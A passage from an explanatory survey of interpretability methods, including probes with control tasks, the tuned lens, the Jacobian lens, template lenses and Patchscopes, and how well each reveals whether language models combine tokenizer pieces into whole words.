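When a probe fails, the information may have disappeared, or it may have moved into a form that the probe can't read. With token erasure, there is strong reason to suspect that the information has changed form. A tokenizer normally splits a word in one fixed way, so anyone who knows that the word is "silences" can work out that its last two pieces are "sil" and "ences". By Harding's measure of information, the uncertainty about the pieces is zero once the word is known. If the state identifies the word, it therefore still contains the information about the pieces, even when probes can't recover it.

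A linear probe would still struggle to use it. To report that the previous piece was "sil", the probe would have to respond to the state for every word whose second-to-last piece is "sil", and those states might have little else in common. It could learn this only from examples of each word, which the probes would usually have lacked because the median test sequence never appeared in the training data. They could learn a general rule for reading pieces stored separately, but this rule would stop working once the model replaced the pieces with a word. We would therefore expect to see erasure if the model switched from one format to the other, though the model might also actually lose the information.

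Words that can be split in more than one way allow a cleaner test. "Table" can enter as "ta" and "ble" or as "tab" and "le", so knowing the word doesn't tell us which pieces the model received. If a probe trained to tell the two splits apart couldn't do so after layer 9, that would be much better evidence that the model had discarded the pieces.

When a probe fails, one further check is to try a more flexible probe, both on the same property and on another that it should be able to detect. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) did this when linear probes trained on one subject area couldn't detect impossible statistics in another. It measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, a small neural network scored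 0.53 on impossible statistics and the linear probe scored 0.52. The same kind of network reached 0.67 on flawed methodology, so it was capable of finding a signal that carried over between subjects.

The other check is to retrain the probe on the cases where it failed. In an OLMo model, a probe trained and tested within one subject area detected the impossible statistics with an AUROC of 0.995, so the model's activations did contain the information, but in a form specific to the subject. For token erasure, the equivalent check would train new probes only on the last pieces of words, using training data that includes the test words in other contexts.

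Irrelevant text can even make a probe fail. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) added meaningless padding to Gemma-2-2B's prompts, and probes fitted to the original states performed worse. The model's own performance also fell, so the padding may have damaged the information and not just moved it. Still, a probe fitted to isolated words should be tested again on words in sentences before anyone uses it there.

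### Predicting whether a split will work

Busigin and Pinter trained a probe to predict whether a model would successfully put a split word back together. Their target was canonicity, the late-layer cosine similarity between the split word and the intact one. They labeled the top fifth of splits as successes and the bottom fifth as failures, and dropped the 60% in between. The probe is just the difference between the average states of the two groups, scaled to length 1:

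d = (μ_success − μ_failure) / |μ_success − μ_failure|

A state's score is its dot product with d. In Llama-2-7b, they computed this score at the last piece after layer 2 (counting from 0), where their causal tests had indicated that two-piece words are mostly assembled.

| Fitted on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| words in isolation | words in isolation | 0.94 |
| words in Wikipedia sentences | words in Wikipedia sentences | 0.97 |
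| words in isolation | words in Wikipedia sentences | 0.91 |

None of the test words appeared in the training data. Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. The direction fitted on isolated words worked less well on words in sentences at deeper layers, where information from the rest of the sentence had reached the word's last piece.

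So the state after the third layer already indicates whether the state at layer 30 will resemble the intact word's. The probe doesn't identify which word the model has formed. Dropping the middle 60% of splits makes the task easier, so the AUROC would presumably be lower if all splits were included.

Part of the probe's success may come from the last piece alone. Several of the failures that Busigin and Pinter print end in a single letter, such as show + n, media + n and corpo + r. Keeping the test words separate doesn't rule this out, because a probe can learn from media + n that a final "n" predicts failure and apply this to show + n. They found that the AUROC rises over the early layers, so the last piece's starting vector can't explain all of the probe's success. When they shuffled the labels, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, which shows that the fitting procedure doesn't produce high scores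 from noise. But shuffling also destroys any link between the label and the last piece, so this test can't show whether the probe uses that link.

### Does the probe learn the task itself?

Probes often detect an answer at an earlier layer than the logit lens does. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, compared the two on analogy questions in Gemma-2-9B. They trained a linear probe at each layer to pick the correct option, and the probe's probability for the right answer typically rose at an earlier layer than the lens's. They attribute the gap to early states whose format doesn't suit U, and Billa's results suggest a similar explanation. Neither study tested word formation.

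We would also see an earlier rise if the probe itself computed part of the answer. This is the main objection to probing, and *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) states it in a general form. If a state preserves its input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it, including tasks that the language model never performs.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. For example, the real task might be to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. In the matching control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 labels at random and keeps it in all contexts, so "dog" might always be an adverb. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorize them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy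 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo, an early language model | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The linear probe and the large nonlinear one did equally well on the real task, but the nonlinear one could also memorize almost any labels. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second, but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this higher accuracy may come from word identity being easier to access in the first layer. A curve of probe accuracy across layers can therefore peak at the wrong layer if memorizing is easier in some layers than in others.

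Control tasks remain a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the state encodes the property. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that this inference assumes the state contains no information about the random labels. Each label depends only on the word, so a state that identifies the word contains the information needed to determine its label. High accuracy on the control task may therefore be due as much to the state as to the probe.

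For word formation, this weakness could be useful, because word identity is exactly what we want to detect. Suppose we split "inside", "outside", "input" and "output" after their first part and give "inside" and "output" the label A, and "outside" and "input" the label B. If the state at the last piece only adds a vector for the first piece to a vector for the second, then a linear probe's scores must satisfy

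score(inside) + score(output) = score(outside) + score(input)

because both sides contain the same four pieces. The probe can't place both A words above its cutoff and both B words below it. It could do so if the model had formed four separate word vectors. A linear probe that learned many such arbitrary labels, and applied them correctly in new sentences, would be evidence that the model had combined the pieces. A nonlinear probe would prove less, since it could combine them itself.

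A control task should also keep the suspected shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would help when copied into a run that answers directly. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, with an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B. An equivalent control for Busigin and Pinter's probe would shuffle successes and failures only among splits that share a last piece.

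Testing a probe on held-out words is the simplest protection against memorizing, because memorized training words don't help with new ones. Both Kaplan et al. and Busigin and Pinter did this. A probe with one label per word can't be tested this way, because it has no label for a new word, so it can only be tested on its training words in new contexts.

Another baseline is to run the analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) did this with BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple probe still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. A random network has learned nothing about opinions, but its activations still carry traces of the input words, and the probe can learn which words are positive. A random network would probably also let a probe at "ble" recover the earlier "ta", because attention mixes in earlier positions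 even without training. The probe should do much worse at telling unseen words from shuffled pieces. The comparison would show how much of the 89% comes from what the model learned.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a line of work that treats probing as an estimate of mutual information, where a more expressive probe can give a better estimate. Another approach measures how many bits it takes to describe the probe or its training data, so that easily accessible information counts for more. Which probe is suitable depends on the claim being made, and a powerful probe suits only the weakest claim, that a word can be recovered.

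### Accurate for the wrong reason

Even a selective probe with perfect accuracy on new words may respond to something other than its target. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple demonstration, which carries over to words and nonwords. Let T be 1 for a real word and 0 for a nonword, and let N be 1 for a familiar sequence and 0 for an unfamiliar one. Compare two scores:

s₁ = T
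s₂ = T + 0.5N

Under s₂, every real word scores at least 1 and every nonword scores at most 0.5. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, although familiarity affects only s₂.

Klein found the same problem in real probes on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One set of probes was trained to judge whether restaurant reviews were positive about the service, using reviews in which opinions of the food and the service usually matched. Klein then tested the probes on versions of the reviews in which only the opinion of the food had changed. Among probes with statistically equivalent accuracy on Qwen, this change shifted the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between positive and negative reviews. On Gemma, the range was 25% to 63%. A probe's accuracy did not reliably predict its sensitivity to the unwanted property, as the correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the tests.

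Training on data in which the two properties were unrelated removed most of the effect. Such data is hard to collect for words, because nearly all nonwords are unfamiliar. However, Klein also got better results by choosing the probes that did best on cases where the two properties conflict. For the word/nonword test, these would be rare words like "Unitarianism" and common strings that aren't words, such as frequent typos or variable names. If the classifier accepted the typos and rejected the rare words, it would mostly be measuring familiarity.

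## Lenses fitted to each layer: the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens need only ordinary text, whereas a probe needs labeled examples, and what it detects depends partly on how the researcher chose them. Each lens applies a fitted matrix to the hidden state at a given layer, then applies the model's unembedding matrix U. Because U is unchanged, either lens can return any token in the vocabulary.

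The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both address a weakness of the logit lens, which reads an early state as if it used the final layer's coordinates. Suppose a two-dimensional model records "cats" in the first entry and "dogs" in the second at layer 5, but the other way round at the last layer. The layer-5 state for "cats" is (1, 0), and the logit lens returns "dogs". A matrix that swaps the two entries corrects the mistake. The tuned lens finds such a matrix by training it to match the model's final predictions, while the Jacobian lens finds one by measuring how small changes to a state affect the last layer.

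### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens by adding two corrections to the logit lens. The logit lens leaves out whatever the remaining layers would add to the state. If those additions don't average zero, the model may depend on their average as a constant, and a state without it may look unlike anything U normally receives. The first correction is therefore a learned vector b for each layer. The second is a learned matrix A, because the way hidden states vary also drifts with depth and often changes sharply at the last layer. The result is

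tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution at the same position. Belrose and colleagues started with A as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Because the lens is trained to match the model's predictions rather than the correct answers, training doesn't reward it for learning information the model lacks. It can still learn to predict, from an early state, an answer that the model computes only in later layers.

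In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens, meaning it gave the actual next token a higher probability on average, and it was much less biased toward certain tokens. A lens fitted to one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers. In Pythia 12B, performance dropped more between layers whose states varied in less similar ways (the rank correlation between the drop and similarity was −0.78). This supports the idea that coordinates drift gradually through the network.

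*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) compares the two lenses at every layer of GPT-2 Small, using 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. The table shows how often each lens ranked the actual next token first. Layer 0 is the first layer after the embedding.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
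| 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The tuned lens led by 5 to 8 points from layer 0 to layer 9. This lead may not mean much in the lowest layers, because roughly one word in twenty of English text is "the", so a lens that always guessed "the" would score about 5%. Both lenses improved fastest between layers 6 and 9, so the correction raised the scores more than it changed where they rose fastest.

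Balogh also recorded the earliest layer at which the tuned lens ranked the right token first. The lens did this at some layer for 47% of tokens, but the model's final output was right for only 39%. So for at least 8% of tokens, the lens was right at some layer but the final output was wrong. Some of these early matches were probably due to chance, so a lens may show a word before the model's prediction has settled.

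The tuned lens has a more basic limitation for studying word formation, because it learns to reproduce the model's next-token prediction. If "table" in "she set the table for six" is split into "ta" and "ble", a perfect tuned lens would show "for" at "ble" from the earliest possible layer and might never show "table".

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures effects instead of learning to predict. If we change one entry of a hidden state very slightly, every entry of the final state may change a little. The Jacobian is the matrix of all these rates of change. Attention carries information forward, so a change at position t can affect the final state at t and at every later position t'. The lens averages all of them:

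J = average of ∂h_final(t') / ∂h(t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t' ≥ t

There is one such matrix for each layer. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, computed it from 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens. In their main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured effects on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual final steps:

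J-lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

If J is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Apart from normalization, each token's score is the dot product of h with the token's row in UJ. Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors and use them to both read and change states.

The J-lens averages Jacobians over many prompts to separate a word from how the model uses it in one context. For example, strengthening "Mars" in the hidden state may make "red" more likely in a prompt about the planet's color and "fourth" more likely in a prompt about the order of the planets. Over many prompts, these particular effects should mostly average out and leave what they have in common, such as a greater chance of saying "Mars". However, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the individual Jacobians.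 A J-lens readout therefore describes what a state tends to make the model say, which may differ from its effect in a given prompt.

The average includes later positions because a model may prepare a word long before outputting it. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", although the next word is "plays". Including later positions could also help the J-lens detect a word the model has just read. "Table" seldom follows itself, but a text that mentions a table often mentions it again, so the state at "ble", the word's last token, may make "table" more likely later. The J-lens can detect that effect even though it uses the output table, U.

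It is less clear how much the later positions contribute. Gurnee and colleagues tried several versions of the lens, including one restricted to the present position, and describe the results as fairly consistent. Nanda reads the same results differently, noting that the single-token versions were only slightly better than the logit lens and that the later positions account for the rest of the improvement.

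*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two lenses on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26, while the J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first in layers 22 to 24. In this example, the choice of lens changes where the concept first appears by about five layers.

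### Why a derivative differs from a prediction

The tuned lens and the J-lens both apply one matrix per layer, yet they often return different words. A small example shows how this can happen. Let x be the strength of "Mars" in a hidden state, and suppose x is always either 0 or 1. The later layers set the final score for "Mars" to x. They set the score for "red" to 3 if x is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. For a state with x = 1, the two methods give these scores:

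| Method | "Mars" | "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear prediction of the final scores | 1 | 3 |
| Derivative multiplied by x | 1 | 0 |

The linear prediction is fitted to data in which "red" always accompanies "Mars", so it returns "red". The derivative measures the effect of a tiny change in x, which never crosses the threshold, so it returns "Mars". Nanda gives essentially this explanation. A regression picks up whatever the later layers usually compute from a concept, whereas a very small change does not trigger that computation.

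In the example, x is never close to 0.5. If x followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) instead, some states would lie near the threshold, where a tiny change has a large effect on "red". The average derivative would then equal the slope of the best-fitting line, by a theorem called Stein's lemma. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses this type of argument to present the J-lens as an approximation to the best linear readout of the model's expected outputs, with extra terms for departures from the Gaussian case. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* objects that hidden states are far from Gaussian, since a few of their entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

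The two lenses give different readouts, which is consistent with this objection but doesn't prove it. They would differ somewhat even if the states were Gaussian, because the J-lens covers later positions and the tuned lens matches probabilities at the current one.

### Looking for words the model never writes

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts to compare the three lenses. Each prompt requires an intermediate word that is neither in the input nor the model's next token. This word is always a single token, and the researchers looked for it at one chosen position.

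| Prompt set | Intermediate word to find | J-lens lead over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | a linking fact, such as "Mars" when the answer is "red" | modest |
| Association | a concept that a passage evokes but doesn't name | modest |
| Multilingual | an English word, when the prompt is in another language | substantial |
| Order of operations | a partial result, such as 21 in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | substantial |
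| Poetry | a planned rhyme | substantial |
| Typo | the correct spelling of a misspelled word | substantial |

A word counted as recovered at k if it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. Gurnee and colleagues combined the share of words recovered over a range of k into one score, which is 1 if a lens always ranks the word first. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets and the tuned lens lowest. On the association and poetry sets, the tuned lens recovered almost nothing. The next token at the chosen position in those sets is a period or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token is unlikely to show the intermediate word.

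One multihop prompt describes a planet without naming it and asks for its color. Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. As depth increases, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the same upper layers but returns fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks in some layers. The researchers say the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. Only the tuned lens would support a claim that the model "has the answer by layer 38", and the lens itself may have computed "red" from "Mars".

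The typo set comes closest of the six to testing word formation, because the model has to get from a misspelling such as "resturant" to "restaurant". Success is good evidence that the model has identified the word, since the correct token was never in the input. But the score counts a match at any layer, so it doesn't show at which layer the word appeared.

### Removing and swapping words

A lens can find a word along a direction that the model doesn't use. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether each lens's vector for the intermediate word affects the output. In the first test, they removed the part of the hidden state that lies along the vector v:

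new h = h − (h · v / |v|²) v

On the multihop prompts, removing the J-lens vector changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector, measured by the KL divergence between the outputs before and after removal.

A large change doesn't prove that the vector stands for the intended word, because removing any direction that many later computations depend on would also disrupt the output. The second, more specific test calculates how much of a state lies along the vectors for two words, swaps the two amounts, and leaves everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. In an example that *J-Space* retells, swapping "spider" for "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the number of legs in the answer from 8 to 6, which random damage would be unlikely to do.

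In models of three sizes, swaps along J-lens vectors changed the top answer to the expected one much more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors did, but they were still far from reliable. In a related experiment, the researchers swapped one concept for another in prompts that used it in different ways. For example, replacing France with China should change a capital to Beijing and a language to Chinese. *J-Space* reports success in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 of 192 when the swaps were twice as strong.

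Nanda expects errors in the vectors to matter more for such changes than for reading. If a J-lens vector covers only part of the model's representation of a word, removing it leaves the rest in place, and adding more of it also adds more of its error. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the word.

### The best predictor and its bias term

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how closely each lens matched the model's next-token predictions, and found the reverse order. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens was worst through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens. Agreement with the final output is therefore a poor way to choose a lens for finding intermediate words.

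In the early layers, the tuned lens did better than the logit lens because it adds the same vector, b, to every state, whatever the input, not because it decodes the state better. From layer 0 to layer 33, the two lenses' vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet the lenses gave very different distributions. The cosine compares only the linear part of each lens, so it ignores b. When Gurnee and colleagues removed b, the difference between the distributions almost disappeared, which shows that the matrix A contributed almost nothing.

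A constant can improve predictions by raising the scores of common words, such as "the" and "of", but this improvement doesn't show whether the state at "ble" contains "table".

The result doesn't necessarily mean that early states already share the final layer's coordinates. If A starts as the identity, as in the original recipe, training might leave it nearly unchanged because a useful linear correction was hard to find. The result also comes from Anthropic's models, so the tuned lens's early lead in GPT-2 Small may have a different source. Fitting a version with b alone would show how much of that lead remains.

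### Similar vectors, different words

Gurnee and colleagues compared pairs of lenses by taking the cosine between their vectors for the same token, averaged over the vocabulary, and by measuring how often both lenses ranked the same token first.

| Layers | Vectors | Readouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33 | J-lens almost at right angles to the other two | almost no agreement |
| About 38 to 58 | J-lens and logit lens rise from near 0 to about 0.7 | J-lens and logit lens still seldom agree |
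| About 62 to 92 | — | J-lens and logit lens converge, tuned lens stays apart |
| Last few | all close to 1 | all agree |

In the second row, the vectors have become fairly similar, but the lenses still return different words. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. At that angle, a J-lens vector of length 1 has a component of length 0.70 along the logit-lens vector and one of length 0.71 at right angles to it. A hidden state may line up with either component, so the two lenses can return different words.

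The large vocabulary makes disagreement even more likely. Suppose the scores of 100,000 tokens follow a bell curve under each lens, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two lenses. The top token under one lens would score about 4.4 standard deviations above the average. Its expected score under the other lens would be about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, and roughly 100 tokens would score higher. So two lenses can assign each token broadly similar directions and still almost never agree on the top token. An offset shared by all the vectors could also raise the average cosine similarity without making the lenses agree on individual words.

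These are the layers where the J-lens most often finds intermediates that the logit lens misses. Despite a cosine of 0.7, the lenses are not interchangeable, because they give different results about which words are present.

### Two attempts to replicate the results

The J-lens did worse than the logit lens in an independent test on GPT-2. The test used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token at each layer. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and better at only 1 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium, by a negligible margin. In the early layers of GPT-2 Small, the J-lens's median rank for the token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's was between 1 and 43.

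This test measured how well the lenses recovered the next token, the task on which Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens weakest. It included no intermediate words, so it is weak evidence about whether the J-lens finds them. But the tester also scored the next five tokens of the text, where a lens that averages over later positions might be expected to do better. The J-lens did worse there too, typically giving the right token a probability thousands of times lower in the small model. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 to compute J made almost no difference. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less room for improvement.

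In the same test, much of the apparent success in the early layers came from favoring common tokens. Both lenses apply GPT-2's final normalization, which adds a learned bias that favors these tokens (its effect on a token's score correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency). Removing that effect worsened the logit lens's rank at the first layer tested from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992.

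In another variation, the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J. The J-lens then did better at 7 of 11 layers, but it returned only nine distinct top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries mostly reflected two of the outlier dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel had found in GPT-2. A study of word formation should therefore check which words a lens returns as well as how highly it ranks the target.

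Nanda's replication, part of a review that Anthropic had invited, used a much larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda and two colleagues computed J from only 25 sequences of 128 tokens, skipping the first four positions because their states were unusually long. Gurnee and colleagues had found that ten sequences were enough to beat the other lenses. Nanda's team also wrote new prompts for all six sets to suit Qwen's abilities.

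| Prompt set | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | replicated |
| Typo | replicated |
| Association | low scores, but judged a success |
| Multihop | weak, and swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Poetry | failed |
| Order of operations | failed |

The association scores were low partly because the new prompts allowed only one correct word. Nanda saw related words rank well above unrelated ones. On the multihop set, the vectors for pairs such as "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related that swapping the countries partly swaps the answers too. Nanda attributes this to the facts being too easy, and attributes the two failures to a possible error or a weaker model.

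Nanda concludes that the core claims hold, including that the J-lens is better than the logit lens. The results for the individual sets are more mixed, with two clear successes out of six. However, the result for the typo set, which is the most relevant to word formation, replicated.

### The noisy first third

A more serious problem with using the J-lens to find where a word forms is that its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts the informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the depth. But Busigin and Pinter found that Llama-2-7b does most of its combining of two-piece words in the first three of its 32 layers. If other models behave similarly, a word could form many layers before the J-lens can show it.

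The noise could mean that early states contain nothing the model is ready to output, or that the lens fails to read what is there. A later variant, the R-lens, suggests that the lens causes at least part of the noise. It changes how derivatives pass back through the normalizations and feed-forward blocks, so that fewer errors build up over many layers. On the misspelled word "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never showed the word at that position. A word that appears in a J-lens reading is therefore present by that layer in a form the model could output, but it may have been there much earlier.

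### Words longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so it can't return a whole multi-token word. When Claude read a transcript involving blackmail, the J-lens showed "black" and "ext", presumably the start of "extortion". For "photosynthesis", it showed "phot". Extending the method to whole words isn't simple, because the chance that the model says the second token depends on whether it has already said the first.

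Gurnee and colleagues built the template lens for such words. They started with a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, they had Claude write short passages that led up to w and stopped just before it. They ran the model on these passages and averaged the hidden states at the last position, which gave a mean μ_w for each word and layer. The word's template is

template = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

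where μ is the average over all words, Σ is the covariance of the states, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. This is nearly the same formula as for a linear probe, with one class per word. The template is the direction that best separates states just before w from states just before other words.

On 126 multihop prompts with intermediates of one to four tokens, the J-lens did well on single-token intermediates but much worse as they got longer. The template lens did about equally well at every length. Swaps followed the same pattern. When the model was asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, replacing the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" did not.

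Because the template lens is fitted to correlations, it shares some of the tuned lens's faults. It sometimes gives the answer prematurely in early layers, and it ranks a few words near the top in many texts where they seem irrelevant. Even at the last layer, its top ten words included the model's actual next word only 67% of the time.

Its templates also come from states just before a word. To test whether a model has formed "unhappiness" at "appiness", we would need to know what the state looks like just after the word. The two states may share a direction, but the method doesn't guarantee it. A researcher could build a second set of templates from passages that end with the word, but these might detect the word's last piece instead of the whole word.

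The fixed word list is another limitation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) tested the template lens on 2,400 prompts and five open models, with a list of 38,400 concepts. On average, the target was among the top ten results in 21.7% of cases, but the list contained only 25.7% of the targets. Adding the missing targets raised the top-ten rate to between 67.5% and 80.8%, depending on the model.

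Their own method, Concept Lens, takes likely first tokens from the J-lens instead of relying on a fixed list. The model completes these tokens into phrases such as "black hole", and the method derives a vector for each phrase. The target ranked in the top ten in 36.6% of cases with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens.

Gong and colleagues tested these vectors on 500 words that are single tokens in all five models, splitting each in two so that "airport" became "air" and "port". They asked the model to remember the split word and then gave it the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." They derived a vector from the states in that sentence and compared it with the J-lens vectors of all 500 intact words. The right word ranked first in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases. When they instead used the J-lens vector for the first piece alone, the right word ranked first in at most 58.2% of cases, and when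 they used the average of the vectors for both pieces, it did so in at most 66.8%.

The comparison with the averages makes it unlikely that the model only kept the two pieces side by side. Since the states come from a later, unrelated sentence, the model must also have carried the word forward. But choosing among 500 words is easier than choosing among a whole vocabulary, and the test doesn't show at which layer "air" and "port" became "airport".

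## Letting the model put a hidden state into words

The template lens can name a word of several tokens, but only if the word is on a list that researchers drew up beforehand. A model that writes text can spell out any word one token at a time. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability to read hidden states. It copies a state from one run of a model into a second run on a different text, then lets the model write.

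Suppose we want to know how a model represents the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" after layer 4. We run the model on a source prompt containing only this name and save the hidden state at the last token, "Wales", after that layer. Next we write a target prompt, which lists a few names with a short description of each and ends with the placeholder "x". We run the model on the target prompt up to a chosen layer, replace the state at "x" with the saved one, and run the remaining layers. The model then continues the text, and the examples steer it toward describing what the saved state represents.

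The second run can't attend to "Diana" or "Princess", so its output must come from the saved state, the target prompt or the model's weights. Layers are numbered from 1, and each state was inserted at the same layer it came from. With Vicuna 13B, a version of Llama tuned on instructions, the output changed as follows:

| Layer | Description of "x" |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | a country in the United Kingdom |
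| 3 | a country in Europe |
| 4 | a title of female sovereigns and queens consort |
| 5 | the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates and her marriage |

With each layer, the state at "Wales" seems to include information from tokens farther away. Neither the logit lens nor the J-lens could have produced these descriptions, because both return only single tokens.

The logit lens is a special case of the method. If we insert the state after the last layer, the model applies only the final normalization and U to it, so the model's next token is the lens's readout. The tuned lens first applies a trained map to the state and then does the same.

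Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the three methods on how often they gave the model's own top next token. Their target prompt was a series of tokens, each repeated after an arrow, with the placeholder at the end. In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, this prompt beat the logit lens and the tuned lens from layer 10 upward, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10, all three methods did badly. The prompt equaled the logit lens, and the tuned lens was slightly better. Llama-2-7b mostly processes two-piece words in these early layers, but the test measured the next token, not the present word. The example of Diana suggests that a prompt written for the present word can work in early layers too.

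### "Repeat this word twice"

Kaplan and colleagues applied Patchscopes to multi-token words, which they couldn't test with their input-embedding lens. They ran Llama-2-7b on words from Wikipedia, each with the 100 tokens before it, and saved the hidden state at the word's last token after every layer. They gave the model the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with one saved state in place of the input embedding of X. They counted a success if the model generated all the word's tokens.

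Given states from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated 64% of the words, which is impressive because it had never received such vectors as input in training. For 77.4% of the words, the state from at least one layer was enough for the model to repeat them.

The rate fell after layer 7, whereas the lens retrieved the most split words at about layer 15. The two tests used different words, so we can't compare the curves directly, but the early fall is probably due more to the state's format than to the word being lost. A state from layer 15 has changed a great deal since the input, and the bottom layers may not be able to process it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which an untrained copy of a model wrote nonsense when given a state from a middle-to-late layer as if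 it were a token embedding.

A model could also repeat a word without understanding it. To repeat "unhappiness", it only has to output "un", "h" and "appiness" in order, so a hidden state that merely stored those three pieces side by side would be enough. One could check this with the nonwords that Kaplan and colleagues made by shuffling pieces. If the model repeated "nonwith" as reliably as "unhappiness", the repetition test would mostly be measuring memory for pieces.

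### Turning decoded states into new tokens

A more demanding test is to add the state to the vocabulary permanently and see whether the model can use it in ordinary text. For each new word, Kaplan and colleagues took the state from the earliest layer at which Patchscopes recovered the word. They rotated it into the format of E to make an input row, and separately into the format of U to make an output row. They left out words that Patchscopes never recovered.

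They then trained two correction matrices, one for all the new input rows and one for all the new output rows, and left the rest of the model frozen. This took up to 30 minutes on one GPU. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure starting from the average of the word's pieces in E and in U.

The table shows how often Llama-2-7b predicted the next token correctly. For new words, either the new token or the first of the word's usual pieces counts as correct.

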